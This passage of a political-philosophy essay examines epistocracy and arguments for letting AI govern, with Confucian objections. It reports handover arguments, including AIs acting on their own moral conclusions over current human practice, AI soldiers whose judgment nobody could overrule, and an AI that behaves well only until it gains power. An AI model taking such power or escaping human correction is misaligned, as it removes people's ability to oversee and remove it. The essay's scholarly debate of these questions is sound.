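Under an epistocratic veto, a democratic legislature would still make the laws, but a council of people who had passed a competence test could strike them down. Brennan's council could not pass laws or appoint anyone to office. Caplan has suggested giving a veto over "uneconomical" laws to the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president. Such bodies resemble Bai's upper house. They can stop a harmful tariff, but they can't make a legislature act, so they would do little about the neglect of climate change that worries Bai.

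In enlightened preference voting, the most unusual form of epistocracy, everyone votes, but the official result is an estimate of how the same public would have voted if it had been better informed. Brennan (2016), who also calls it a "simulated oracle", would have citizens state which candidates and policies they support, take a test of basic political knowledge, and disclose demographic information. Ahlstrom-Vij calls his version "modelled democracy" and insists that it is not a form of epistocracy, because it restricts nobody's right to vote.

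### How enlightened preference voting works

The calculation builds on Althaus's research. A statistician fits a model that relates each person's preference to their test score and to characteristics such as income, age, race and religion. The statistician then raises everyone's score to the maximum, keeps their other characteristics the same, and recalculates the probability that each person would support a policy. The average of these probabilities is the estimated support among an informed public. In Althaus's survey data, the estimates differed from the recorded results by an average of 6.5 percentage points, a gap often large enough to change the majority position.

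A simplified, hypothetical referendum shows how this could reverse a result. Of 1,000 voters, 600 belong to group A and 400 to group B. Group A has 120 informed members, of whom 84 (70%) support the measure, and 480 uninformed members, of whom 192 (40%) support it. In group B, 120 people support it, with the same 30% rate among informed and uninformed members. The measure gets 84 + 192 + 120 = 396 votes, or 39.6%, and would fail under ordinary majority rule.

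To estimate the informed vote, the statistician assumes that all of group A would vote like its informed members. That gives 0.70 × 600 = 420 supporters. Group B still has 120, so the total is 540, or 54%, and the measure passes.

The result depends on several choices that the votes do not determine. The table compares this estimate with four others, each made from the same votes with one choice changed.

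| Method | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the votes as cast | 39.6% | Fails |
| Estimate separately for groups A and B | 54.0% | Passes |
| Ignore the groups | 45.0% | Fails |
| Divide group A into city and country | 43.2% | Fails |
| Use a harder knowledge test | 48.0% | Fails |
| Attribute half the gap in group A to knowledge | 46.8% | Fails |

If the statistician ignores the groups, the estimate is the level of support among all informed voters. Suppose half of group B is informed. The informed public then has 120 people from group A and 200 from group B, and 144 of these 320 support the measure. Group B influences this estimate more than its share of the population justifies, because a larger proportion of its members are informed.

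More detailed groups can also change the result. Suppose 200 members of group A live in cities and 400 in the country. Among the informed members, 76 of the 100 in cities support the measure, as do 8 of the 20 in the country. Applying these rates to everyone in each place gives 152 + 160 = 312 supporters in group A, or 432 with the 120 from outside it. Each informed country member now stands for 20 people, so the estimate depends heavily on a small sample.

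The estimate also depends on the test. Suppose that under a harder test only 60 people in group A count as informed, and 36 of them support the measure. Estimated support in that group falls to 60%, and the total to 48%.

The last row concerns cause and effect. The 54% estimate assumes that knowledge causes the whole 30-point gap between informed and uninformed members of group A, but people who already favoured the measure may have been more likely to read about it. If learning more would close only half the gap, 55% of the uninformed members would support the measure once informed, and total support would be 46.8%. The measure would pass only if knowledge accounts for more than about 72% of the gap, and we can't tell from a single vote whether it does.

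Ahlstrom-Vij discusses which characteristics the model should hold constant. If it holds too few constant, it describes a generic informed person instead of an informed version of each voter, but holding too many constant can hide the effects of knowledge. He would generally not hold authoritarian tendencies constant, for example, because becoming informed early in life may affect whether people develop them.

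He tests the method on survey data about Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In the sample, 49.4% had voted to remain. His main model estimated that 54.5% of an informed public would have done so. Leaving out party identity and union membership raised the estimate to 55.7%, while adding a measure of authoritarianism lowered it to 51.9%. Remain narrowly lost but had a majority in all three estimates, so in this case the choice of model did not affect which side won.

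When models give different results, Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of all the reasonable ones. In the invented referendum, the average of the five estimates is 47.4%, so the measure fails. If officials accept only the models that gave 54% and 48% as reasonable, the average is 51% and the measure passes. Averaging makes any single model less important, but someone still has to decide which models to include.

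Enlightened preference voting allows a model's output to override votes, whichever model is chosen. In the invented referendum, 604 out of 1,000 people vote against the measure, yet it becomes law. This is still far from general rule by an AI, because the model has to start from what people say they want, and people can set its terms in advance. Brennan would also publish the raw data so that newspapers and political scientists could check the calculation. But anyone who accepts the system accepts that a machine's estimate of what people would want can bind them even when it contradicts their votes.

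### The demographic objection

In surveys of political knowledge in the United States, white people score higher on average than black people, men higher than women, and the rich higher than the poor. Most forms of epistocracy would therefore give more power to already advantaged groups. According to the demographic objection, this makes epistocracy unjust. Some critics consider the unequal distribution of power unjust in itself, while others expect it to produce worse decisions.

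In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Gibbons (2025) sets out Sean Ingham and David Wiens's version of the second complaint. Knowledge may improve people's political judgment, but whatever led them to acquire it may also make their judgment worse. University teaches people about politics and may also prejudice them against certain parties. Many people follow politics closely because they are committed partisans, who tend to process political information in biased ways. If nobody can rule out such hidden biases, nobody has good reason to expect epistocracy to produce better decisions, even without proof that informed voters would choose worse.

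Brennan answers the complaint about unequal power by comparing voting with surgery. If a history of oppression keeps members of some groups out of medical school, he argues, the oppression is unjust, but requiring surgeons to have medical degrees is not. But patients from a group with few surgeons can still get good operations, whereas a group with few voters may lose political influence over schools, policing and the other conditions that kept its members from passing the test.

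Brennan also argues that democracies have the same problem, because advantaged citizens vote at higher rates even where voting is compulsory. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), a post on the blog 200-Proof Liberals, he ranks eight systems from least to most extra power for the advantaged. The first four are enlightened preference voting, the enfranchisement lottery, democracy with compulsory voting, and democracy with voluntary voting. Plural voting is seventh and restricted suffrage is last. The ranking is Brennan's rough judgment, and it counts against the voter exam he defended in 2011.

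Enlightened preference voting does well on this ranking because the estimate preserves each group's share of the population. But it can adjust only for characteristics that officials record. If the informed members of a group are more partisan than its other members, the estimated effect of knowledge will include the effects of their partisanship. So the system largely meets the complaint about representation but is still open to the one about hidden bias. The lottery is less open to that complaint because people are selected for training at random rather than by their interest in politics, although some of those selected may still refuse to take part.

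Gibbons accepts the worry about hidden bias but applies it to democracy too. He once proposed looking for tests that could select people who are both knowledgeable and relatively unbiased, but here he grants that such tests may be infeasible. He argues that uninformed voters also have biases, and that large, diverse electorates may be polarized or ignorant, which could cancel out any benefit of diversity. If possible hidden defects are enough to dismiss epistocracy, they are also enough to dismiss claims that democratic reforms would lead to better decisions. Someone living under an epistocracy would have no more reason to expect better decisions from democracy than someone living under a democracy would have to expect them from epistocracy. Gibbons extends the point to existing institutions such as independent central banks, arguing that the mere hope of wiser decisions is not a good reason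 to put them under more democratic control.

This reply removes one argument for democracy but doesn't add one for epistocracy. Brennan thinks there are good grounds to presume that some feasible epistocracy would perform better than democracy, but that presumption also fails if hidden biases make the comparison impossible. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, who is sympathetic to Brennan's criticisms of democracy, raises a similar doubt on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, where he suggests that epistocracy's biggest shortcoming may be that "we lack the knowledge necessary to make it work well."

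Universal suffrage may also have an advantage that does not depend on voters' wisdom. Malcolm argues in *Epistocracy and Public Interests* that governments have to take account of the interests of everyone who can vote, or risk losing power. A government can safely ignore people who failed a voter exam, however well the remaining voters understand economics. Enlightened preference voting partly avoids this problem because everyone's vote enters the calculation. But parties would then compete for the preferences that the model attributes to people, and if a group's actual demands differed from those preferences, parties could ignore the demands without risking defeat.

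## The case for letting a superhumanly capable AI govern

Brennan's simulated oracle would still start from what voters said they wanted. Other writers defend giving AI systems the power to decide for themselves. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander does so most directly in *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

### Handover without succession

Alexander complains that critics confuse "successionism" with "handoverism". Successionism holds that AIs should take over from humans, by killing them or overriding their interests, which he thinks would be very bad. He finds handoverism plausible. It holds that humans should put their own interests first, but that having aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests well.

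Alexander suspects that handing government to an AI sounds absurd mainly to people who see the state as the highest expression of a nation's life and want a leader who is one of their own. He prefers the liberal view that the state is a service provider, which helps individuals achieve their goals by supplying public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would eventually use them, and he would likewise replace legislators with an AI that did their job better.

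The comparison between a robot legislator and automated rubbish collection is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a human being could properly hold office, but it is less useful for deciding who should be in charge. When a city automates its rubbish collection, the council still decides how often to collect and can cancel the contract, and residents broadly agree on what a clean street looks like. A legislature decides which services the state provides and who pays for them, so a robot legislator would be doing the council's job as well as the collector's.

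### AI soldiers and an AI president

Alexander describes several forms of handover, from weaker to stronger, starting with the army. In his view, officials who want to be tyrants can't succeed because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to carry out orders. Most workers and soldiers believe in democracy and would turn on a leader who openly abandoned it. Once AI can replace both groups, a president or a handful of officials could seize power without them. The coup might also be permanent, because advanced technology could let the winners control everyone else's minds.

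It is hard to decide whose orders AI soldiers should follow. If they obey the president, the president can stage a coup at any time. If every order needs approval from the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those officials can agree to share power among themselves. In principle, each order could require approval from most voters through private cryptographic keys, but Alexander doubts anyone would build such a system. He concludes that AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy itself, as many human soldiers are now. He admits that this already hands power to AI, since the government would ultimately depend on what AIs value.

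Alexander calls this proposal "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. That army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. AI soldiers loyal to democracy would likewise have to judge when an elected president had stopped being democratic, and nobody could overrule them. But keeping AI out of civilian office doesn't settle who commands an automated army, so people who want no AI in government still need an answer to Alexander's problem.

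Alexander next proposes an AI president. He asks why honest AIs should not govern if the AI soldiers are fair and honest but the politicians are corrupt and win elections with AI-optimized propaganda. He imagines a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president of the United States, and a 2028 election in which JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez face a perfectly aligned "Claude 10", a future version of Anthropic's AI model. This AI is smarter than its rivals and cannot lie. It wants only to serve the American people and the world, consults wiser people where it falls short, and has policy views closer to the voter's than any other candidate's.

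Alexander finds it hard to see a good reason to vote for anyone else. He argues that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama can't have been looking mainly for a president who resembled them. Bad politicians also do great damage, and he thinks fifty more years of political decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation.

The example is appealing partly because Claude 10 is elected. Voters authorize it to govern, so its supporters don't need Estlund's authority tenet, the claim that superior knowledge itself warrants power. Someone could vote for it and still deny that its ability gave it any right to rule before it won. It could also be removed from office, at least on paper. But if the army consists of AIs too, removing a president who refused to leave would depend on them.

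### Why an AI might outdo human rulers

Alexander stipulates that his candidate is better than its rivals. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives reasons to expect such AIs. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Adelstein thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers can build them with moral aims, whereas humans evolved through a process with no moral aim. They could also be much more intelligent, which would matter for problems such as dividing the resources of space without wasting them in competition. And they could respond to threats that develop faster than humans can make decisions.

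The argument about virtue shows that very virtuous AIs are possible, but developers may aim at virtue and miss, or aim at profit. Adelstein accepts this and would hand over most decisions only after AIs had met six conditions:

- **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** They are good at moral philosophy and want to find the right answers.
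- **No lock-in.** They will change their values in response to new evidence.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences stay stable unless they have good reasons to change them.
- **Intelligence.** They are capable enough for the decisions they take over, and vastly superior to humans before they take over most of them.
- **Testing.** They have made good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company, and people have then gone through a period of making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

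He says Claude is not yet coherent enough to be president, but he suspects that if it were, he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

Adelstein also responds to the objection that handover would disenfranchise people. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, and notes that few people object to denying children the vote. He adds that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs governed the rest of space. His main reply is that digital minds, or AI systems with experiences of their own, could one day vastly outnumber humans, and a human government might ignore their suffering. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rough estimate of a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and concludes that handover would be expected to benefit at least billions of beings for each person it disenfranchised.

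With numbers that large, even tiny changes in probability matter. If handover improved each digital mind's chance of a good life by one in a million, the expected gain would be a billion good lives per human. But an equal rise in each mind's chance of a terrible life would make the expected loss just as large, so the numbers make the choice important without favouring either side. The choice depends on whether AI rulers would treat digital minds better than human rulers would, which Adelstein thinks likely because the AIs would decide on explicitly moral grounds.

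This goes beyond Alexander's handover, since human interests no longer come first. Adelstein wants AIs to act on their moral conclusions even where these diverge from current practice. In Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. As one route to handover, he also suggests giving digital minds political rights, after which they would eventually outvote humans. This route has little to do with competence and relies on equal votes, which epistocrats reject.

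### Sætra's division of labour

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, proposes a narrower role for AI, in which people decide society's goals and AI works out how to achieve them. He calls this technocracy because power goes to experts in science and technology, whereas in an epistocracy it goes to experts in politics.

Sætra, a Norwegian political theorist, starts from three premises. The first is that people should evaluate policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and that discovering those values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that society should implement the policies that rank best by those values. The third is that AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in some areas of science and engineering and on some complex social and economic questions. He did not think AI in 2020 could support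 a full technocracy, and he calls his paper "null and void" if AI never can.

To set technical questions aside, Sætra imagines that a society has found a "magical decision box" that takes goals and constraints and returns decisions. In rigorous tests it has significantly outperformed human experts and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He asks whether the society should use it, and considers five objections.

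One objection to AI rule comes from Aristotle, who called humans political animals. If people need to take part in politics to flourish, better policies may not make up for losing that chance. Sætra replies that most people take little part in politics now, and that Aristotle can also be read as ranking the philosopher's life above the statesman's. AI technocracy might even increase participation, because people can join a debate about basic values more easily than one about technical policy.

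Another objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that citizens would be equally free to debate the direction of society and equally excluded from making policy, and so more equal than they are in any democracy. Equal exclusion is a weak answer by itself, since a dictator's subjects have it too, so his reply depends on citizens having real control over society's goals. As an example of how they might get it, he cites WeBuildAI, a project whose participants helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The service became more efficient, and people saw its results as fairer.

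A third worry is that machines cannot be moral agents, so they should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would rule out even automatic braking assistance in cars. He adds that a machine that cannot be moral cannot be immoral either, so power might not corrupt it. The braking example shows that the objection is too broad as he states it, but a critic could avoid the example by limiting the objection to binding political decisions.

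The last two objections are that nobody could understand the AI's decisions and that nobody would be accountable for them. Sætra replies to the first that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and that people can judge an AI by its results. He responds to the second by suggesting that its producers be made legally responsible or that a human council supervise it. But a council that can't follow the AI's reasoning would also have to judge it by results, and the results of a pension reform, for example, may not be clear for decades.

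Sætra concludes that none of the five objections defeats AI technocracy, provided that it meets two conditions. First, people must be able to monitor the AI, step in when it fails and scale back its use. Sætra illustrates this need with the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted many machine-learning models because their developers had trained them on normal behaviour. Second, humans must keep control of society's fundamental goals through a democratic process.

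The second condition makes Sætra's AI a delegate, and his scheme has the same weakness as values-only voting, because goals are rarely precise enough to leave only technical questions. One of his examples is an AI that controls traffic lights and speed limits to keep traffic moving while minimizing casualties. It can't set a speed limit without knowing how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a death. Citizens are making policy again if they have to answer thousands of such questions, and the AI is choosing among values if it answers them instead. Sætra recognizes that technical issues are also political, but his division of labour needs a way to separate technical questions from political ones.

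He later became more critical of technological solutions to political problems. On the podcast Pondering AI, he criticized the hope that people can "optimize away" the social and political side of life. A University of Oslo article reports his view that if human involvement in politics matters, people may need new and stronger arguments for it.

### Objections that apply only to human experts

Critics of epistocracy have mostly had human experts in mind. Donahue claims that their most popular objections do not apply to AI, which is clearly true of some of those objections.

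The demographic objection is the easiest to answer. A voter exam gives more power to groups that score well on it, but when an AI rules, no citizen has more political power than another. Sætra makes a similar point about what he calls the "technocrats are people, too" arguments. As he acknowledges, human biases often reappear in algorithms, so an AI might still treat some groups worse than others. That would be a reason to think its decisions were bad, but it would not give one group of citizens power over another.

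Ingham and Wiens's worry about hidden bias also loses its force, because Donahue's AI is by definition more reliable than any person or group, even with its biases counted. This standard is demanding, since an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time would fail it in Lai's jury-theorem example, where the majority was right about 98 per cent of the time.

These replies depend on the AI meeting the definition, which someone would have to show. Even if it does, other objections remain. Estlund doubts that reasonable people will ever agree on a test of competence, and people who disagree about justice will also disagree about how often an AI is right. Malcolm argues that governments can safely ignore people without votes, and this objection becomes more serious if nobody votes. A government chosen by people who passed an exam at least has to please them, but an unelected AI would have no electoral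 reason to please anyone. Donahue himself rejects AI epistocracy for a separate reason, which is that it denies a people the chance of moral achievement.

### From lotteries to AI

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) arrives at AI rule by starting from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to have randomly selected citizens make the laws. Each legislature would deal with a single issue, such as agriculture, and have about 300 members serving three-year terms, with a hundred replaced each year. Members would meet several times a year and could call on experts for advice, but the experts would have no power themselves.

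Guerrero argues that this system would resist capture, meaning control by a private party for its own ends. Bribing a member of one of its legislatures would buy one vote in 300, on one subject, for at most three years, while paying a rising politician can buy years of influence over many policies. He expects the system to be more responsive to public opinion than an elected legislature and to govern better.

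Slater then imagines an AI called Landru, named after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*. It learns what people want from surveys or social media, and its policies are far better than the politicians' own. The politicians start adopting whatever it proposes. Eventually one of them goes against its advice, with bad consequences, and the public votes in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically. Landru began as an adviser and ends up making all policy, though nobody planned this.

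Landru seems to do better than Guerrero's legislatures on his two measures, responsiveness and good governance. It could register everyone's views and weigh them equally, change policy as soon as opinion changed, and wouldn't need time to learn about farming. Slater concludes that if these two measures should determine how a society makes its laws, and an AI like Landru exists, the society should use it. He notes that Guerrero doesn't claim that only these measures matter. Slater doesn't believe that either, and uses Landru to argue that the public must also authorize its laws.

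The two systems are less alike than this suggests, because Guerrero's case depends heavily on preventing capture. A lottery divides power among many people for short periods, while Landru would hold all of it indefinitely. Secretly altering Landru would therefore be worth far more than bribing any legislator. Guerrero's system is also vulnerable, as the political theorist Lachlan Umbers has pointed out, because wealthy people could fund the experts who advise its members. But Landru would have a similar weakness if it learned about public opinion from social media, since a well-funded group could flood the platforms with messages.

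### What the arguments assume about alignment

Most of these writers ask what should happen if an AI were both capable and trustworthy. The table lists each main argument and its assumptions separately.

| Writer | Argument | Assumption about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Aligned AIs in office could serve human interests better than politicians do | The AI candidate is perfectly aligned, and the voter knows it |
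| Adelstein | AIs could surpass people in virtue, ability and speed | People will be able to verify alignment, and will normally wait until they have |
| Sætra | AI should choose the means to goals that people set | The imaginary box pursues the goals it receives, while a real AI needs supervision |
| Donahue | The most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI | By definition, the AI's decisions are more likely to be correct |
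| Slater | The case for lottery-chosen legislatures extends to AI | The AI decides ethically and has no desire to dominate humanity |

Alexander expects readers to resist his assumption by predicting that Claude 10 will turn out to be evil, and he asks why they must be so cynical. He argues that machines can avoid human failings, just as a woodworking machine can cut a far more accurate right angle than human hands can. But there is no way to check a leader's motives as simply as anyone can check a right angle with a measuring tool. It makes sense to accept his assumption when asking whether an officeholder has to be human, but voters deciding whether to elect an actual AI have good reason to question it.

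Adelstein comes closest to defending the assumption. He guesses that people will be able to tell fairly soon after advanced AI arrives whether they have solved alignment, and he would hand over power gradually as their confidence grew. If that guess is wrong, his conditions would keep humans in charge, unless keeping them in charge would be even worse than handing over power.

### Evidence of governing competence

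Even an aligned AI would need to be good at governing, and the evidence so far that AI can govern well comes from narrow tasks. In 2020, Sætra pointed to the "AI Economist", a system that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy. It raised productivity while reducing inequality, and coped when simulated taxpayers tried to game the rules. Real taxpayers have more options, such as moving abroad or lobbying for an exemption.

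*Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used evidence from Thailand, reports that algorithmic systems can outperform traditional approaches to complex social problems such as allocating public health resources. The system keeps competing aims separate instead of combining them into a single score, so people can see the trade-offs and decide between them. The study recommends pairing algorithms with human judgment, and adds that better performance does not automatically make algorithmic government legitimate. Its results therefore support using AI as an adviser more than as a ruler.

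Forecasting tournaments test a more general skill. Entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while one who gave it a 50% chance scores 0.25. An AI that consistently beat the best human forecasters would have shown that it understood a lot about how the world works.

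A ruler also has to know what would happen under policies it might reject. A minister deciding whether to raise a tax needs one forecast of inflation with the increase and another without it. Only one of those futures will happen, so the organizers of a forecasting tournament can score only one of the forecasts, and an entrant with an excellent record could still be badly wrong about the alternatives. Most forecasters also have little effect on the events they predict, whereas people change their behaviour when a government announces a policy.

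No test has measured whether an AI would run a country better than an elected government. Such a test would have to cover conflicts between goals that citizens rank differently, policies that take decades to work, and crises unlike anything in the AI's training. One of Adelstein's proposed trials is to have an AI run a company, but success would be limited evidence because companies have simpler goals than governments. Adelstein wrote in June 2026 that AI models still struggled with long tasks and sometimes stated false things as fact, although he expected rapid improvement.

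No test has compared an AI ruler with a human government that has the same AI as an adviser. A government that takes the AI's advice benefits from its superior knowledge without giving it power. Giving it power helps further only when people would reject good advice or act on it too slowly. Adelstein expects this to happen often, especially with moral advice that people find surprising. But people sometimes reject bad advice too, so a fair comparison would have to count the mistakes they prevent as well as the ones they make.

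## Whether an AI could meet the Confucian criteria for office

Bell is a leading defender of government by people of superior ability and virtue. He does not want machines to govern, even though a capable enough AI might seem to meet many of his criteria for office. In *Just Hierarchy* (2020), he and Wang Pei argue that machines exist to serve human ends and should stay subordinate to people.

### Why Bell and Wang want machines to stay subordinate

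*Just Hierarchy* defends five kinds of unequal relationship, each on a different principle. Hierarchies between lovers or family members are acceptable if the roles shift over time, and hierarchies between states are acceptable if both sides benefit. According to a review by Chen (2021), rulers may stand above citizens if the system promotes officials who have above-average ability and will put the public before "their own private and family interests". The last chapter is about machines, and its title refers to the need for "a master-slave relation".

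Bell and Wang argue mainly that machines have no consciousness or feelings, so people may treat them as tools. They also draw on Marx's idea of higher communism, in which machines do the necessary labour and people are free to develop their talents. In the Center on National Security's interview *Just Hierarchies in China and as Model for Other Nations* (2020), Bell says that the political community must make sure machines serve human needs, because advanced AI could reverse the relationship. He later replied to *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, a blog post by the philosopher Stephen Angle, calling the slave metaphor "not exact" and suggesting that "master-servant" might have been better.

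Zhu (2023) explains in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Bell and Wang expect AI to cause only ethical dilemmas in the short to medium term. In the long term, they think people will need a powerful organization that represents the majority's interests to keep the machines subordinate, and they propose the Chinese Communist Party. They argue that technology companies seek profit and would resist regulation, whereas the party is supposed to serve the people. David Lyle Jeffrey, reviewing their book in the religious journal First Things, objects that their argument treats the most powerful people as the fittest to govern. In his reply to Angle, Bell describes the party's leadership as second best to an enforceable international agreement, and requires a party "truly committed" to higher communism. He adds that the gap between China's meritocratic ideal and its practice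 has been growing, so his proposal depends on a better party than the one that exists.

The point about feelings does not rule out a machine holding office. It may mean that nobody owes a machine respect, but a ruler does not need a higher moral status than the people it governs, just as an elected minister can give citizens orders without being their moral superior. Confucians also regard ruling as a form of service, so a machine that exists to serve people could in principle do so by governing. Bell and Wang's principle for rulers, taken literally, even suits a machine rather well, because a machine has no family to favour.

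Bell and Wang's *In defence of hierarchy* describes an imaginary country called Equality, where people respect even intelligent machines as equals. Bell and Wang reject such equality, and they fear a future in which machines enslave people. An AI that governed in the public interest would neither be people's equal nor enslave them. Bell and Wang could still object that people might lose control of it, but that depends on whether anyone could remove it, a separate question from its fitness for office.

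### Ability and social skill

Intellectual ability is the easiest Confucian criterion for an AI to meet, because it concerns what a ruler can work out, not how the ruler does it. But Tan (2024), in *Merit and Inequality*, finds that early Confucian texts understand merit in a way contrary to technocratic expertise, so even outstanding intellect would be a small part of the case for office. An examination result would also show less about an AI than about a person, because years of studying the Confucian classics may make someone a better person, while an AI could write an excellent essay on them without caring about anything in them.

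Judgment requires knowing what a law is for, just as Xunzi's official has to know what the markers in the river are for before he can move them. An AI could probably learn the purposes of most laws from their texts and history. When those purposes conflict, it would also need the right priorities, which are a matter of virtue.

Bell's way of estimating social skill, by traits such as age and gender, would not work for a machine. A selector would have to look at how people respond to the machine. If the point of social skill is to win cooperation and get policies carried out, a convincing imitation might work just as well as actual social skill.

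Bell and Wang give a reason to be wary of that imitation. They would restrict a cute care robot if elderly parents came to believe that it truly cared about them and began to prefer it to their own children. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, suggests making such robots ugly. An AI ruler that charmed citizens with displays of affection would create the same illusion across a whole country. An AI ruler could still show social skill without feigning affection, by explaining its decisions clearly, bargaining fairly and keeping its promises.

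People may also defer to a machine too readily. In Zhu's example, a robot treats autistic children, and their parents and doctors stop monitoring the treatment closely because they think the robot knows more than they do. Zhu suggests designing robots to show their limits, such as by sometimes refusing a task or requiring the user's attention. The same design would suit an AI in government, although it might make the AI less persuasive.

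### Virtue with and without feeling

An AI could easily meet Bell's minimum standard of virtue, which is honesty with public resources. It has no relatives to appoint and no use for bribes, although the people who control it might be corrupt. It would be harder for an AI to meet the fuller standard, which requires humaneness, the central Confucian virtue. Mencius traced humaneness to a heart that "cannot bear to see the suffering of others", and called compassion its "sprout", an innate beginning that people can cultivate. If compassion is a feeling and machines have no feelings, an AI could not develop humaneness in this way.

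Mencius also described good government in a way that depends less on the ruler's heart. *Disaster, Heaven, and Political Responsibility* (Kim, 2023) distinguishes the Kingly Way, or rule by a morally perfect sage, from the "humane government" that Mencius recommended to the far from virtuous rulers of his own time. Such a government is humane mainly because it benefits the people. An AI could adopt all the policies of Mencius's model, King Wen, who taxed farmers one part in nine, charged no taxes at markets or border stations, did not punish offenders' families, and attended first to widows, widowers, orphans and others with nobody to help them.

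Kim, a political theorist in Hong Kong, thinks that a purely policy-based reading leaves out the character trait that makes humane government stable. He quotes the philosopher Eric Hutton, who argues that people whose good character persists when circumstances change can maintain institutions that help everyone else behave well. On this account, compassion matters because it makes a ruler reliable, so something else might make a ruler reliable too. Xunzi appealed to self-interest, arguing that rulers should look after the people because rulers benefit from doing so. A machine without feelings or needs would have neither motive, so its developers would have to give it another. If they succeeded, it might be more dependable than a compassionate king who gets tired or has favourites.

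Mencius contrasted the true king with the hegemon, who relies on force and "pretends to being humane". An AI that served people reliably without acting as if it had feelings for them would not be pretending, but one that behaved well only until it had enough power to stop doing so would be a hegemon.

A Confucian could still say that being moved by suffering is part of humaneness, even if something else could produce the same conduct. Mencius rebuked King Hui of Liang for having fat meat in his kitchen and fat horses in his stables while people starved outside. The king shocks us partly because he could live with this. A machine that fed everyone without feeling anything would not share his fault, but it would still lack the virtue he lacked. The disagreement is then about whether a ruler needs that virtue once everyone has been fed.

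### The ruler as an example

In the *Analects*, a ruler governs partly by example. Confucius compared the virtue of a gentleman to the wind and that of ordinary people to grass, which bends when the wind blows. He also said that people governed by punishments will avoid them without feeling shame, while people led by virtue and ritual will feel shame and correct themselves. A good ruler is supposed to improve citizens' characters as well as their circumstances.

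People probably could not emulate some of a machine's good qualities. An official who turns down a bribe shows others how to resist temptation, because the official could have enjoyed the money, but a system with no use for money cannot show them this. Mencius said that Heaven prepares a person for great responsibility through hunger, poverty and failure, and a machine has no such history for people to learn from.

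But people can learn from role models they have never met. Confucians have revered the sage-kings Yao and Shun for more than two thousand years because of stories about them. Citizens might copy an AI's patience with its critics, or its habit of stating the best case against its own decisions, even if neither took the AI any effort.

Bell's 2026 essay discusses the related case of teaching. Bell thinks an AI cannot replace a good teacher, who sets an example, earns the student's trust and shares rituals such as eating, drinking and singing together after class. He would accept an AI as a second choice where no human teachers are available. Alexander could make the same exception for politics, since his case for an AI president is partly that the available politicians are so bad. Citizens of a large country also rarely eat or sing with their rulers. They do know teachers and local officials,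 who could remain human under an AI ruler. Bell's argument is therefore stronger against automating all of government than against automating only the ruler's role, though the *Analects* puts the most weight on the ruler's example.

### Responsibility for what the ruler did not cause

Most defenders of political meritocracy assume that virtuous leaders produce good outcomes, a view that Kim (2024) calls performance meritocracy in *Political Meritocracy for Responsibility*. In his alternative, responsibility meritocracy, merit depends mainly on whether leaders take responsibility for the consequences of their decisions and, more importantly, for situations largely outside their control, such as natural disasters and structural injustice.

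Kim (2023) finds this kind of responsibility in Mencius. King Hui told Mencius that when the harvest failed on one side of the river, he moved people and food to the other side, and asked why his population still did not grow. Mencius replied that the king let dogs and pigs eat food meant for people, and did not distribute food while people died on the roads. He compared a ruler who says "It was not I; it was the year" to someone who stabs a man and blames the weapon.

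Kim argues that Mencius rejects the idea that rulers answer only for harm they cause. Private people can fairly blame bad luck, but a ruler is responsible for everyone's welfare, whatever threatens it. A ruler who stops blaming the weather may also notice how his own policies made a bad harvest worse.

Suppose an earthquake kills 3,000 people in a country governed by an AI. The system accurately reports that an earthquake of that size happens there once in 500 years and that most of the collapsed buildings are older than its government. If it stopped there, it would be giving King Hui's excuse. To meet Mencius's standard, it would have to rehouse the survivors, find out which safety rules it should have changed, and change them. None of this requires feelings, and a system with no reputation to protect might admit its mistakes sooner than a minister would. It also matters less that developers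 determined how the AI behaves, because this kind of responsibility doesn't depend on having caused the harm.

But Kim also says that a leader must bear the burden of what happens. Yi Yin felt that if a single man or woman missed the benefits of good government, it was as if he himself had pushed them into a ditch. A minister who resigns after a disaster gives up something of value. An AI could apologize and let another system replace it, but if nothing matters to it, it loses nothing. Its developers or a supervising council could bear the burden instead, but then they would have the merit Kim describes, rather than the AI. Since Kim regards political responsibility as an extension of the ruler's humane heart, whether an AI could meet this criterion also depends on whether it can feel.

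### The dilemma about virtue

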